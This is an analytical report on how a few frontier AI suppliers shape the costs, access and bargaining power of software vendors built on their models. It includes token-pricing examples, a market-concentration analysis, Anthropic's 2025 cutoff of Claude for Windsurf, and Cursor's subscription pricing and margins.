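# How the concentration of frontier AI models among a few firms affects the software vendors that build on them

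## How software vendors get access to frontier models, and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest frontier language models, and thousands of software companies that could not afford to train their own buy access to them. In this report, a supplier is a company that makes a frontier model and sells access to it, and a vendor is a company whose software product runs on a supplier's models. Two of the largest vendors are Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Microsoft's GitHub, which makes the programming assistant Copilot.

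The suppliers also sell their own applications, called first-party products. Anthropic fully launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and OpenAI sells a similar tool, Codex. A programmer can therefore use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through either a vendor's tool or Anthropic's own. The vendor is then paying a competitor for the models its product relies on. How much this matters depends on what the supplier is free to change, how quickly the vendor can switch to another model, and how much the supplier needs the vendor's money.

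### One request, from the editor to the model and back

Suppose a programmer asks the assistant in an IDE (integrated development environment, the editor in which programmers write, run and test code) to repair a failing test. The editor sends the request, the open file and the error message to the vendor's servers. These run the harness, the software that gives a model files, tools and instructions and carries out the model's actions. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and any other parts of the program that look relevant.

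The vendor's servers then send the whole text to the supplier's API, the metered interface through which outside software reaches the model. The supplier's system splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and runs the model on them. The first reply is usually a request to open another file or run the test, rather than a finished repair. The harness does so, appends the result and sends everything again, because the model retains nothing between calls. Even a small repair can take ten rounds.

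The supplier charges for tokens in both directions, and more for those the model writes. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* gives the list price of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 4 models in May 2026 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Say the first call carries 20,000 tokens, the model writes 500 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each round lengthens the conversation by 2,000. The ten calls then carry 20,000 + 22,000 + … + 38,000 = 290,000 input tokens, of which only 38,000 are new. For repeated text that its servers have kept in a cache, Anthropic takes 90 percent off. Leaving aside any fee for storing the text, the bill comes to about 26 cents:

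| | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 38,000 | $3.00 | $0.114 |
| Repeated input | 252,000 | $0.30 | $0.076 |
| Output | 5,000 | $15.00 | $0.075 |
| Total | 295,000 | | $0.265 |

Without the cache discount, which the supplier sets, the same repair would cost the vendor about 95 cents, more than three times as much.

The programmer may see none of this. If the vendor charges a flat $20 a month, that fee covers the supplier's bill for about 75 such repairs, and the vendor loses money on any beyond that. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed in October 2026, gives some indication of a supplier's own costs (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28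 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Prices also have to recover another $9.7 billion spent on computing for research and future models, so the remaining 85 cents is not all profit. Still, the figures suggest that a supplier's own tool uses tokens at a cost well below the list price that a vendor pays.

Anthropic in turn rents much of its computing power from cloud companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's obligations to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at no less than $269 billion. These three companies also resell Anthropic's models, so many vendors buy the models from the same companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

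### Four routes to a model

The request above took the simplest route, a direct contract with the supplier. The vendor opens an account, accepts the supplier's terms and pays by the token. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the fastest way to start, with almost no hardware to buy, but note that it leaves the buyer relying heavily on the provider for security and availability. Their guide, *Buy versus Build an LLM*, is written for governments, but its reasoning also applies to companies. Larger customers can bargain. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens. These contracts limit a vendor's freedom to leave, but whether they also limit Anthropic's freedom to stop serving the vendor depends on private terms.

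Vendors can buy model access through a cloud platform, which puts another company between them and the model's supplier. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to developers. A vendor that already runs its software on one of these clouds can add the models to the same bill. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, found that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google. A cloud company may also sell a dedicated instance, a copy of the model that serves one customer. Lu and colleagues count a stable model version among its advantages, since the model does not change unexpectedly under the customer's software, but the arrangement is economical only at sustained high volume. If a supplier no longer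 wants a vendor's business, how far the cloud contract protects the vendor depends on the agreement between the supplier and the cloud company, to which the vendor is not a party.

Under a "bring your own key" arrangement, the user pays the model supplier directly and enters the account key in the vendor's tool. The vendor doesn't pay for the tokens, so it avoids the risk that a few heavy users will consume the subscription income from many light ones. But it also earns nothing on the tokens, and its customer now has an account with a company that may sell a competing tool.

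The remaining route is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's servers. The vendor runs it on machines it owns or rents, usually after adapting it to the task. Lu and colleagues judge such adaptation far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it leaves the vendor in full control of the result. Nobody can withdraw a copy the vendor has already downloaded. But the vendor must pay for hardware even when it sits idle, employ people who can run it, and accept a model some months behind the frontier.

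Vendors can mix these routes, sending hard requests to a frontier model under contract and routine ones to an open-weight model. Lu and colleagues recommend diversification whichever route a buyer takes, and extend the advice to hardware and energy. A vendor with two model suppliers still depends on a single company if both suppliers run in that company's data centers.

### What a vendor can lose

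The plainest loss is the model itself, when a supplier closes the account or refuses to renew. Several other losses leave the contract standing.

Timing is one of them. Demand shifts quickly to new models. According to Azhar's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. A vendor that receives each new model two months after the supplier's own tool would spend a third of that six-month window selling the older one. Early access lets a vendor adjust its harness before launch day, and a supplier can grant it to one vendor and refuse it to another without breaking any promise.

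Capacity matters almost as much. Suppliers cap the number of tokens a customer can use in a given period. Computing power does run short, and suppliers must then divide it among vendors, their own products and research. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) quotes a draft prospectus, reviewed by Reuters, in which Anthropic described future demand for advanced AI as "limited principally by the availability of compute." *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at rates well above those in its long contracts. When a vendor receives too little capacity, its users see slow answers and error messages in its product.

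A vendor that sets its subscription fee expecting tokens to get cheaper loses money if they don't. In the summer of 2025, The Information reported that Cursor and other buyers were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly holding prices steady after a couple of years of cuts.

Features and terms are easier to overlook. Features include the cache discount in the example above and the length of text a model accepts. Rules on data can also decide a sale, because a vendor whose clients forbid outsiders to keep their data cannot offer a model whose provider keeps it, however good the model is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data-retention problems with the model Claude Fable among the causes of a rough third quarter for Anthropic.

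### Why switching takes work

In theory, a vendor that dislikes its supplier's terms can switch to a rival in an afternoon, because the suppliers' APIs are similar. Each accepts a list of messages and a list of tools, and returns text or a request to use a tool. A vendor can often get an answer from a rival's model by changing only the address and the model name in its software.

Getting an equally good answer takes longer. Engineers write a harness's standing instructions by trial and error against a particular model, and wording that stops one model from rewriting files it should leave alone may keep another from making edits the job requires. Tool formats cause similar trouble. One model may edit code most reliably by writing a patch, a compact list of lines to add and remove, while another does better when it quotes the old passage and supplies a replacement. A harness built for the first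 will produce failed edits with the second. So the vendor has to rerun its test tasks, study the new failures, revise the instructions and repeat. It also has to re-estimate costs, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

Users also influence which models a vendor offers. Programmers ask for models by name, so a vendor that drops a popular one may lose customers even if its own tests show no difference in quality. Business customers may have approved a particular model supplier after a legal and security review, and would have to begin another review if the vendor switched suppliers.

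The evidence on the size of these costs is mixed. The Information reported that at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on OpenAI's livestream that Cursor would make GPT-5 its default model in place of Claude. Changing the default can therefore be quick for a vendor that already offers several suppliers' models, though it is a smaller step than removing Claude from the menu would have been. The same month, VentureBeat described switching costs as relatively low and cited a survey in which 66 percent of enterprises had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. That figure hardly supports the description, since companies might stay because they are content or because leaving is expensive.

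PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to twelve months but switching costs last, because customers have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated pipelines that test and release their software. The argument is about businesses that use Anthropic's own tool. If it is right, software vendors are in a worse position, because they can replace the model in their product fairly quickly, but customers who leave for the model supplier's product will be slow to return.

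### How concentrated the supply is

Economists often summarize concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classified markets with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

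Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical leaders at enterprises about their use of language models for the report that VentureBeat cited. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the results. In mid-2025 it put Anthropic at 32 percent of enterprise use, OpenAI at 25 and Google at 20. Squared, those shares add 1,024 + 625 + 400 = 2,049 points to the concentration index. The other 23 percent adds almost nothing if many small suppliers share it, and at most 409 points if no other supplier is larger than Google. The index was therefore between about 2,050 and 2,460. For writing code, Menlo gave Anthropic 42 percent and OpenAI 21, which add 2,205 points before any other supplier is counted.

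The market is highly concentrated but unsettled, and it has changed a great deal since the survey. Menlo put enterprises' spending on model APIs at $8.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue from all sources in the third quarter of 2026 was twice that, at just under $17 billion. In a 2026 note, PitchBook put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 percent, but that figure is not comparable with Menlo's, which counted Claude wherever it ran, including inside vendors' tools. By the autumn of 2026 the advantage had shifted again, and Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth to the strong impression that OpenAI's Astra model made. Revenue would be a firmer basis for market shares than surveys if the suppliers recorded it in the same way, but they appear not to. City AM reports that Anthropic is understood to record some sales through clouds at the full price the customer pays, while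 OpenAI records some of them after subtracting the cloud provider's share.

The HHI also treats every firm as independent, but these firms invest in and buy from one another. Google makes frontier models, invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and resells its models. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to VentureBeat, while its subsidiary GitHub buys from Anthropic. A vendor looking for an alternative may therefore have less practical choice than the index suggests.

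### The suppliers' dependence on their customers

In mid-2025 the largest vendors had considerable power over Anthropic. VentureBeat, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot had brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 30 percent, when its run rate (recent monthly or quarterly sales, annualized) was $4 billion. Both vendors also offered rival models. The Information described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as courting app developers, and its reporter guessed, without confirmation, that OpenAI had offered Cursor a discount for changing its default model.

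Anthropic's draft prospectus confirms the concentration. McEachran reports that two customers, which the prospectus does not name, each accounted for 12 percent of revenue in 2025. That is about $550 million each, out of nearly $4.6 billion. Many readers assume the two are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the draft, traces that identification to guesses by investors.

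In 2026, by contrast, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and the five largest together made up about 25 percent. (McEachran dates these figures to January through September, although the financial statements in that filing ended in June.) Growth explains much of the change. If the two big customers of 2025 had kept spending at the same rate, each would have supplied less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Rijo's account of the amended filing, by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million.

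Anthropic still needs the vendors to stay. Roughly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by consumption, Kahn reports, and their contracts often let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, the company had about $10.8 billion in sales under contract but not yet delivered. Kahn puts its commitments for computing power and chips at as much as $750 billion, much of which it owes regardless of how much its customers use. Rijo's figure, from the November amendment, is higher, at $895.4 billion. Fixed costs on that scale give Anthropic strong reasons to keep selling to vendors, whose users take up its computing capacity. It has equally strong reasons to win those users for itself, because a Claude Code subscriber uses the same capacity and no vendor can move that subscriber to GPT by changing a default.

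The prospectus is most explicit about competition between buyer and seller where Anthropic is the buyer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each its investor, customer, cloud provider, distributor and competitor, and Anthropic cautions that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to Almazora's account of the draft. Anthropic also warns that others could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to computing power. A software vendor could list the same risks for its access to frontier models. Anthropic has responded by leasing chips directly and moving toward dedicated data centers, so that it depends less on the cloud providers.

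Few vendors have the means to do anything comparable, or the bargaining power that Cursor and GitHub had in 2025. A software company that spends $100,000 a year on Claude may have built its whole product around it, but Anthropic takes in that much in less than a minute at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

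## Anthropic withdraws Claude from Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf, a code editor that competes with Cursor, had much less power over its suppliers than Cursor or GitHub did. In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of the Claude capacity that Windsurf bought directly. Anthropic resumed direct sales six weeks later, after a plan to sell Windsurf to OpenAI collapsed.

### From takeover reports to the cutoff

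Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, and in early May that the two had agreed on a price of about $3 billion. Both companies declined to comment, according to Verdict's *OpenAI to acquire Windsurf for $3bn* (2025). On the day of the May report, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement the next day, but none came, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts. Windsurf was therefore still independent, with a likely buyer, when Anthropic withdrew Claude. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) treated the purchase as complete, then added in an update that nobody had confirmed it.

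Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), developers could buy both through the company's API or through two cloud services that resell models, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, a programming agent made by the startup Cognition, seemed to have direct access at launch. Windsurf did not, and its users could reach Claude 4 only by using their own API keys.

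Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to older Claude models about two weeks later. Windsurf wrote in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7, which reasons at length before it answers.

### What users lost and kept

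Users on Windsurf's free plan and on trials of its paid Pro plan lost direct access to the Claude 3.x models. They could still use the models inside Windsurf with their own Anthropic API keys, an option Windsurf added in response. Paying users kept the Claude 3.x models as part of their subscriptions, though Windsurf warned them of short-term shortages. Access to Claude Sonnet 4 did not change, since all users already needed their own key for it.

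Windsurf also cut the price of using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's competing model, by a quarter. It charged for messages in credits, with a multiplier for each model, and it lowered Gemini's multiplier from 1 to 0.75.

Using their own API key could cost users much more than a subscription. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the Pro plan costs $15 a month. In TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), Windsurf vice president Akshat Agarwal said that users of tools with API pricing had reported spending the equivalent of a Pro subscription in a couple of hours. He was promoting Windsurf's flat rate, but heavy users could plausibly run up such bills.

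The change may have saved Windsurf money. Sacra describes the company's gross margins as materially negative, mainly because of what it paid for frontier models, and Windsurf no longer paid for Claude when free users supplied their own API keys. But Windsurf relied on the free plan to attract developers whose employers might later subscribe, and the plan no longer included the models many of them wanted.

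### Why cloud platforms could not fill the gap

Windsurf continued to serve Claude 3.x to paying users through capacity from other inference providers, which are companies that run a model and sell its output. It did not name them, but Amazon and Google are the obvious candidates. Nothing in Windsurf's statement suggests that Anthropic asked any of them to refuse Windsurf's business.

Each reseller has its own machines and sets its own limits, so a vendor that buys from several can use more tokens in total. In March, GitHub added Google Cloud and Anthropic as providers of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to raise Copilot's rate limits (GitHub, 2025). Windsurf, by contrast, lost the capacity it bought from Anthropic and kept only what the resellers had already agreed to supply.

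Getting more capacity from a reseller was difficult that spring. The Information reported on April 21 that some Bedrock customers were hitting usage limits that seemed arbitrary and seeing more frequent error messages, although one large customer had met no constraints. Amazon replied that the limits gave customers "fair access" and did not reflect a shortage, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*. That denial looks weaker given internal documents from the summer of 2025 that described "critical capacity constraints" at Bedrock. ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?* summarizes the documents, which Business Insider obtained.

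Resold capacity could also be worse value. The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits* reports customer complaints that Bedrock lacked prompt caching, which gives a large discount on repeated text.

Windsurf attributed its shortage to the short notice and said more outside capacity was coming, so a few months' warning might have spared its users most of the disruption. Windsurf did not explain why it didn't offer Claude 4 through the resellers, which had carried the new models since launch day.

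### The break-up of Windsurf and the return of Claude

OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate for Windsurf expired in July without a completed sale, as the company confirmed to Garfinkle (2025) in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. The reported obstacle was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, not the loss of Claude. The agreement would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, which Windsurf, a competitor of Microsoft's Copilot, wanted to prevent, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*.

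On July 11 Google announced it was hiring Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of their colleagues. It agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for the staff and a license to Windsurf's technology, but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The license was nonexclusive, so Windsurf could keep using and selling its own software. Five weeks earlier, Windsurf had been steering users toward Google's Gemini as a substitute for Claude.

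Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became chief executive, and on July 14 Cognition announced that it would buy the rest of the company for an undisclosed sum. In *The Next Chapter*, a note to the staff, Wang acknowledged that Windsurf had lost its founders and its research team in the past week.

Cognition was already an Anthropic customer, and its chief executive, Scott Wu, announced the same day that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models," SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Wang said in a video that Windsurf and Anthropic were friends again. On July 16, 55 days after Claude Sonnet 4's release, Windsurf added a note to its June statement saying that all paid users now had direct access to the model, while free users could still use their own API key. In Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025), Wang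 said the company had returned to its original role as neutral ground among competing models.

### The pending sale as a reason

Windsurf said it had told Anthropic that it wanted to keep Claude among its recommended models, and Mohan wrote on X that the company had offered to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry, but it did not allege a breach of contract or of competition law.

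Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded within days at a TechCrunch conference. He gave OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf as the main reason for the withdrawal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also cited limited computing capacity.

The dates support the explanation that Anthropic withdrew Claude because OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic left Windsurf out of the Claude 4 launch about two weeks after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to the purchase, and cut Windsurf's access to older models about two weeks later. Wu promised that Claude would return three days after news that the OpenAI deal had collapsed.

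Anthropic's treatment of other vendors also suggests that it cut off Windsurf because of the possible sale to OpenAI, which set Windsurf apart from them. Claude Code also competes with Cursor, Copilot and Devin, which kept their access, so competition alone cannot explain why Windsurf lost it. Size cannot explain it either, since Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 4 quotes praise from several vendors much smaller than GitHub, including Replit, Sourcegraph and Augment Code.

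GitHub's access to Claude is hard to reconcile with a rule about rivals. Its parent, Microsoft, was a major investor in OpenAI, yet GitHub's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4* (2025) shows that Copilot received Claude 4 on launch day. The difference may be that OpenAI would have owned Windsurf outright, whereas it did not own GitHub. But Anthropic also had much more to lose by applying such a rule to GitHub than to Windsurf. Even if Windsurf had spent as much on Claude as the $100 million in annual revenue that Techzine attributed to it in April, that would have been a twelfth of what GitHub and Cursor together brought in for Anthropic.

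The Decoder suggests another motive, which was to keep Claude's outputs from OpenAI. A competitor can use a model's outputs to train its own, a practice called distillation. But users could still run Claude in Windsurf with their own API keys, and its answers then passed through Windsurf's software, so the cutoff would have reduced this risk but not removed it.

Anthropic also acted on a sale that neither party had announced and that never took place. OpenAI, by contrast, waited for an actual deal before it withdrew its models from Cursor in 2026, a decision that IDC (2026) describes as turning model access into a competitive instrument. A supplier short of computing power has some reason to plan for a customer's likely change of owner, but that doesn't explain the short notice. Anthropic had known of the reported agreement for about four weeks when it cut Windsurf off, and the purchase had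 still not closed.

### Limited capacity as a reason

Anthropic was short of computing power that summer. On July 28, 12 days after Windsurf's paying users got Claude back, it announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, after what it called unprecedented demand for Claude Code, VentureBeat reported. If a shortage had been the main reason for the cutoff, Anthropic would probably not have restored a whole vendor's supply just before rationing its own subscribers. New computing power may have arrived in the meantime, since Kaplan said Anthropic was adding infrastructure from Amazon, but it would be quite a coincidence if it arrived in the same week that the OpenAI deal collapsed.

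Other vendors' access to Claude expanded while Windsurf's was restricted. On June 25, three weeks into the cutoff, GitHub moved Copilot's access to Claude 4 from preview to general availability, according to its *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 are now generally available* (2025). A Windsurf user with a personal key uses as much of Anthropic's computing power per token as one whose tokens Windsurf buys, although far fewer people would have bothered to set up a key.

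Anthropic spokesperson Steve Mnich combined the two reasons when he told TechCrunch that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships." This is probably the most accurate explanation. Anthropic had to choose among customers because its capacity was limited, and the reported sale made Windsurf the lowest priority.

### Whether Windsurf lost customers

There is little evidence that Windsurf lost many users. Agarwal told TechTalks that usage had not dropped significantly while Claude was unavailable, but also that its return had been the "users' #1 request and frustration." As an executive, he had an interest in saying that usage had not dropped, and he gave no figures. Wang reported hundreds of thousands of daily users in July but gave no earlier number for comparison.

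Press reports name one customer who left. Ronald Mannak, a startup founder who had used Windsurf since late 2024, told TechCrunch that he had moved to Cursor in recent weeks because Claude 4 was easier to use there. He therefore left because Windsurf was left out of the Claude 4 launch, not because of the June cutoff, which removed older models. His case suggests that being left out of a launch can hurt a vendor more than losing last year's models, at least among programmers who follow each release closely.

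Sacra estimates that Windsurf's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, doubled from about $40 million in February to $82 million in July, a period that included the cutoff. SiliconANGLE also reported annualized sales of $82 million in July, but Techzine gives $100 million for April, which would imply an 18 percent fall in three months. Wang told the staff that revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter. For both totals to be right, annualized sales to individuals would have had to fall by more than $18 million to outweigh that growth, and nobody reported such a fall. More likely, the April figure was too high or measured something else. Windsurf might have grown faster with Claude, but these figures are not enough to tell.

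Service records are also inconclusive. Windsurf users had elevated error rates with Claude models for two and a half hours on June 30, according to Pingoru's outage log *Degraded Claude Model Availability* (2025). Pingoru's *Elevated Claude Sonnet 4 Errors* (2025) records a longer fault, of more than three hours, on July 22. Windsurf had regained direct access to Claude by then.

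## Cursor, Claude Code and the gap between subscription and API prices

Cursor kept its access to Claude when Windsurf lost it, but it paid Anthropic for every token, at or near the list price. Anthropic meanwhile sold programmers the same models through Claude Code for a flat monthly fee, and a heavy user could get many times more tokens for that fee than the same money would buy through the API.

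### Flat fees in, per-token charges out

Until June 2025, Cursor's Pro plan for individuals cost $20 a month and included 500 requests, with each request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counting as two (Cursor, quoted in Willison, 2025). A subscriber who used only Sonnet could therefore make 250 requests a month at 8 cents each, whether a request was to change one line or write a whole feature.

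A quota like this works as long as requests cost roughly the same to serve, but agents that run for many steps make the costs very unequal. The ten-round repair in the earlier example cost 26 cents at Sonnet's list price. Each round resends the whole conversation, so n rounds take 20,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) input tokens. If the same repair took 80 rounds, with everything else unchanged, it would use 7.92 million input tokens and cost about $3.46, even with the cache discount. That is 13 times the cost for eight times as many rounds, and a $20 subscription would cover only five such jobs. *No More Cheap Claude* puts the price of storing text in the cache at 25 percent above the normal input price, which would add another 13 cents to the 80-round job.

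Cursor similarly explained that newer models could spend more tokens per request on longer tasks. Most users' costs had stayed fairly constant, it wrote, but the hardest requests cost an order of magnitude more. An autonomous coding agent can also generate thousands of prompts a day, while a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

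### The June 2025 price change and the refunds

On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced the request quota on its Pro plan with a limit based on computing cost. It also introduced Ultra, a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage as Pro. Many customers did not understand the new terms, and some ran up unexpected charges.

Much of the anger was about the word "unlimited." According to *Pro Plan Rate Limit Transparency Issues*, a customer complaint on Cursor's forum, the company had advertised unlimited agent requests, but the promise applied only to Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The complaint called this false advertising.

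In early July Cursor (2025) apologized for not communicating the change clearly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4. It said that Pro included unlimited autocompletion, unlimited use of Auto, and $20 a month of frontier model usage at API prices. Customers could buy more "at cost."

Amplifying, a site that compares programming agents, reports that the new allowance covers about 225 Sonnet 4 requests for a median user, compared with 250 under the old quota. But a user whose requests cost ten times as much would get only about 22.

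The change limited Cursor's losses but created little profit. A Pro subscriber who used the full allowance paid Cursor $20 and cost it about $20 in tokens at list price, before any spending on autocompletion, Auto or staff. The larger plans included more usage per dollar. By 2026, according to Amplifying, the $60 plan included $70 of usage at API prices and the $200 Ultra plan included $400. Unless Cursor had a large discount from its suppliers, it lost money on every Ultra customer who used most of the allowance.

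### Cursor's revenue and margins

Despite the dispute, Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to more than $2 billion by March 2026, according to a Forbes report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. The Information reports $1 billion for November 2025 and $2.7 billion for the spring of 2026.

The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was minus 23 percent in the quarter ending in January 2026. The company therefore spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. By the spring the margin had "only recently turned positive." The same column notes that some startups, including Cursor, record part of their spending on models as marketing, which raises their reported gross margin. If the minus 23 percent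 figure reflects that practice, Cursor spent more than $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar of revenue.

Forbes reported that Cursor lost money on consumer subscriptions while its business plans were profitable. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, cites unnamed sources close to the company who say Cursor's overall gross margin was slightly positive for at least its first year of reselling models. If so, growth alone did not cause the losses, and something had made each customer less profitable by late 2025.

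Two changes probably helped the margin recover. Cursor's own models cost it much less to run than Anthropic's large ones, and one of them had become the second most popular model on its platform by March. Cursor also charged business customers more. It had moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and the first renewals under that system came due in 2026. The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness* cites The Information's reporting that the drug company Sanofi and the security firm Druva both faced renewals at about five times the previous year's price.

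An IT consulting firm had paid Cursor about $200,000 for 800 licenses in the year to May, or $21 per license per month. Cursor then asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, or $156 per license per month. After hard bargaining, the firm paid $250,000, or $26. If the first offer was close to what the usage cost Cursor, then Cursor accepted a heavy loss to keep the customer. If it was far above cost, Cursor had tried for a large markup and failed. In either case, the customer had a good alternative to paying the first price.

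Individual users also faced higher prices. Cursor offered extra usage at cost in 2025, but Pike writes in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that it now adds a markup to Anthropic's and OpenAI's API prices for agents that run in its cloud. Pike considers these agents more mature than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own, so Cursor may be able to charge extra for them.

### What the $5,000 figure measures

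The Forbes report also contained the most widely repeated number in the dispute. Cursor estimated in an internal analysis that a subscriber on Anthropic's $200 Claude Code plan could use up to $2,000 of "compute" a month in 2025. By early 2026 the figure was about $5,000, according to a different person who had seen analyses of compute spending. Later accounts often attribute both numbers to Cursor.

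Many readers took "compute" to mean Anthropic's own expense, which would mean the company loses $4,800 a month on its heaviest users. In *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, Alderson argues that $5,000 is what the tokens would cost at list price, and that Anthropic's own cost is about a tenth of that. He compares Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with large open-weight models that many competing companies host. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 sells for $0.39 and $2.34, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for $0.45 and $2.25. The hosts have to cover their costs, so he infers that a model of this size is cheap to serve.

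The weak point is the phrase "of this size," because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. Alderson also makes an arithmetic error. He estimates that one very heavy user consumed $400 to $600 of tokens a day at list price and treats this as matching $5,000 a month, but over 30 days that is $12,000 to $18,000.

Zed (2026), a code editor company with no stake in Alderson's argument, provides better support. It estimated that Claude subscriptions gave users 15 to 30 times as much agent usage as the same money would buy at API prices. For a $200 plan, that is $3,000 to $6,000 of usage at list price, a range that includes $5,000.

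Anthropic's prospectus also suggests a cost far below $5,000. Serving tokens took about 15 percent of revenue, and since subscribers and customers with negotiated discounts pay less than list price, the average cost was probably no more than 15 percent of list price. At that rate, tokens listed at $5,000 cost Anthropic at most about $750 to serve, compared with Alderson's $500. The $5,000 figure is therefore almost certainly a list price. Anthropic still loses money on a subscriber who uses that much, but the loss is a few hundred dollars.

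For Cursor, $5,000 was close to a real cost, because a vendor paying list price would have to spend that much on each of its heaviest users to offer them the same amount of Claude usage.

### A worked example

A hypothetical vendor and its supplier each sell a $200 monthly plan with the same usage limit, worth $5,000 of tokens at list price. The vendor pays list price for tokens, while the supplier's own cost is 15 percent of list price. Alderson cites data from Claude Code's cost-reporting command in which the average developer uses about $6 of tokens a day at list price, and 90 percent use less than $12. Over 30 days, $6 a day comes to $180, which is used here as the median user's consumption. The light user consumes a third of that, or $60, and the heavy user consumes the full $5,000.

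| | Light user | Median user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, at list price | $60 | $180 | $5,000 |
| Vendor's cost | $60 | $180 | $5,000 |
| Vendor's gain or loss on the $200 fee | +$140 | +$20 | −$4,800 |
| Supplier's cost | $9 | $27 | $750 |
| Supplier's gain or loss on the $200 fee | +$191 | +$173 | −$550 |

The vendor loses money on anyone who uses more than $200 of tokens at list price. The supplier breaks even at $200 ÷ 0.15, or about $1,333. Every customer whose usage falls between those two figures is profitable for the supplier but not for the vendor.

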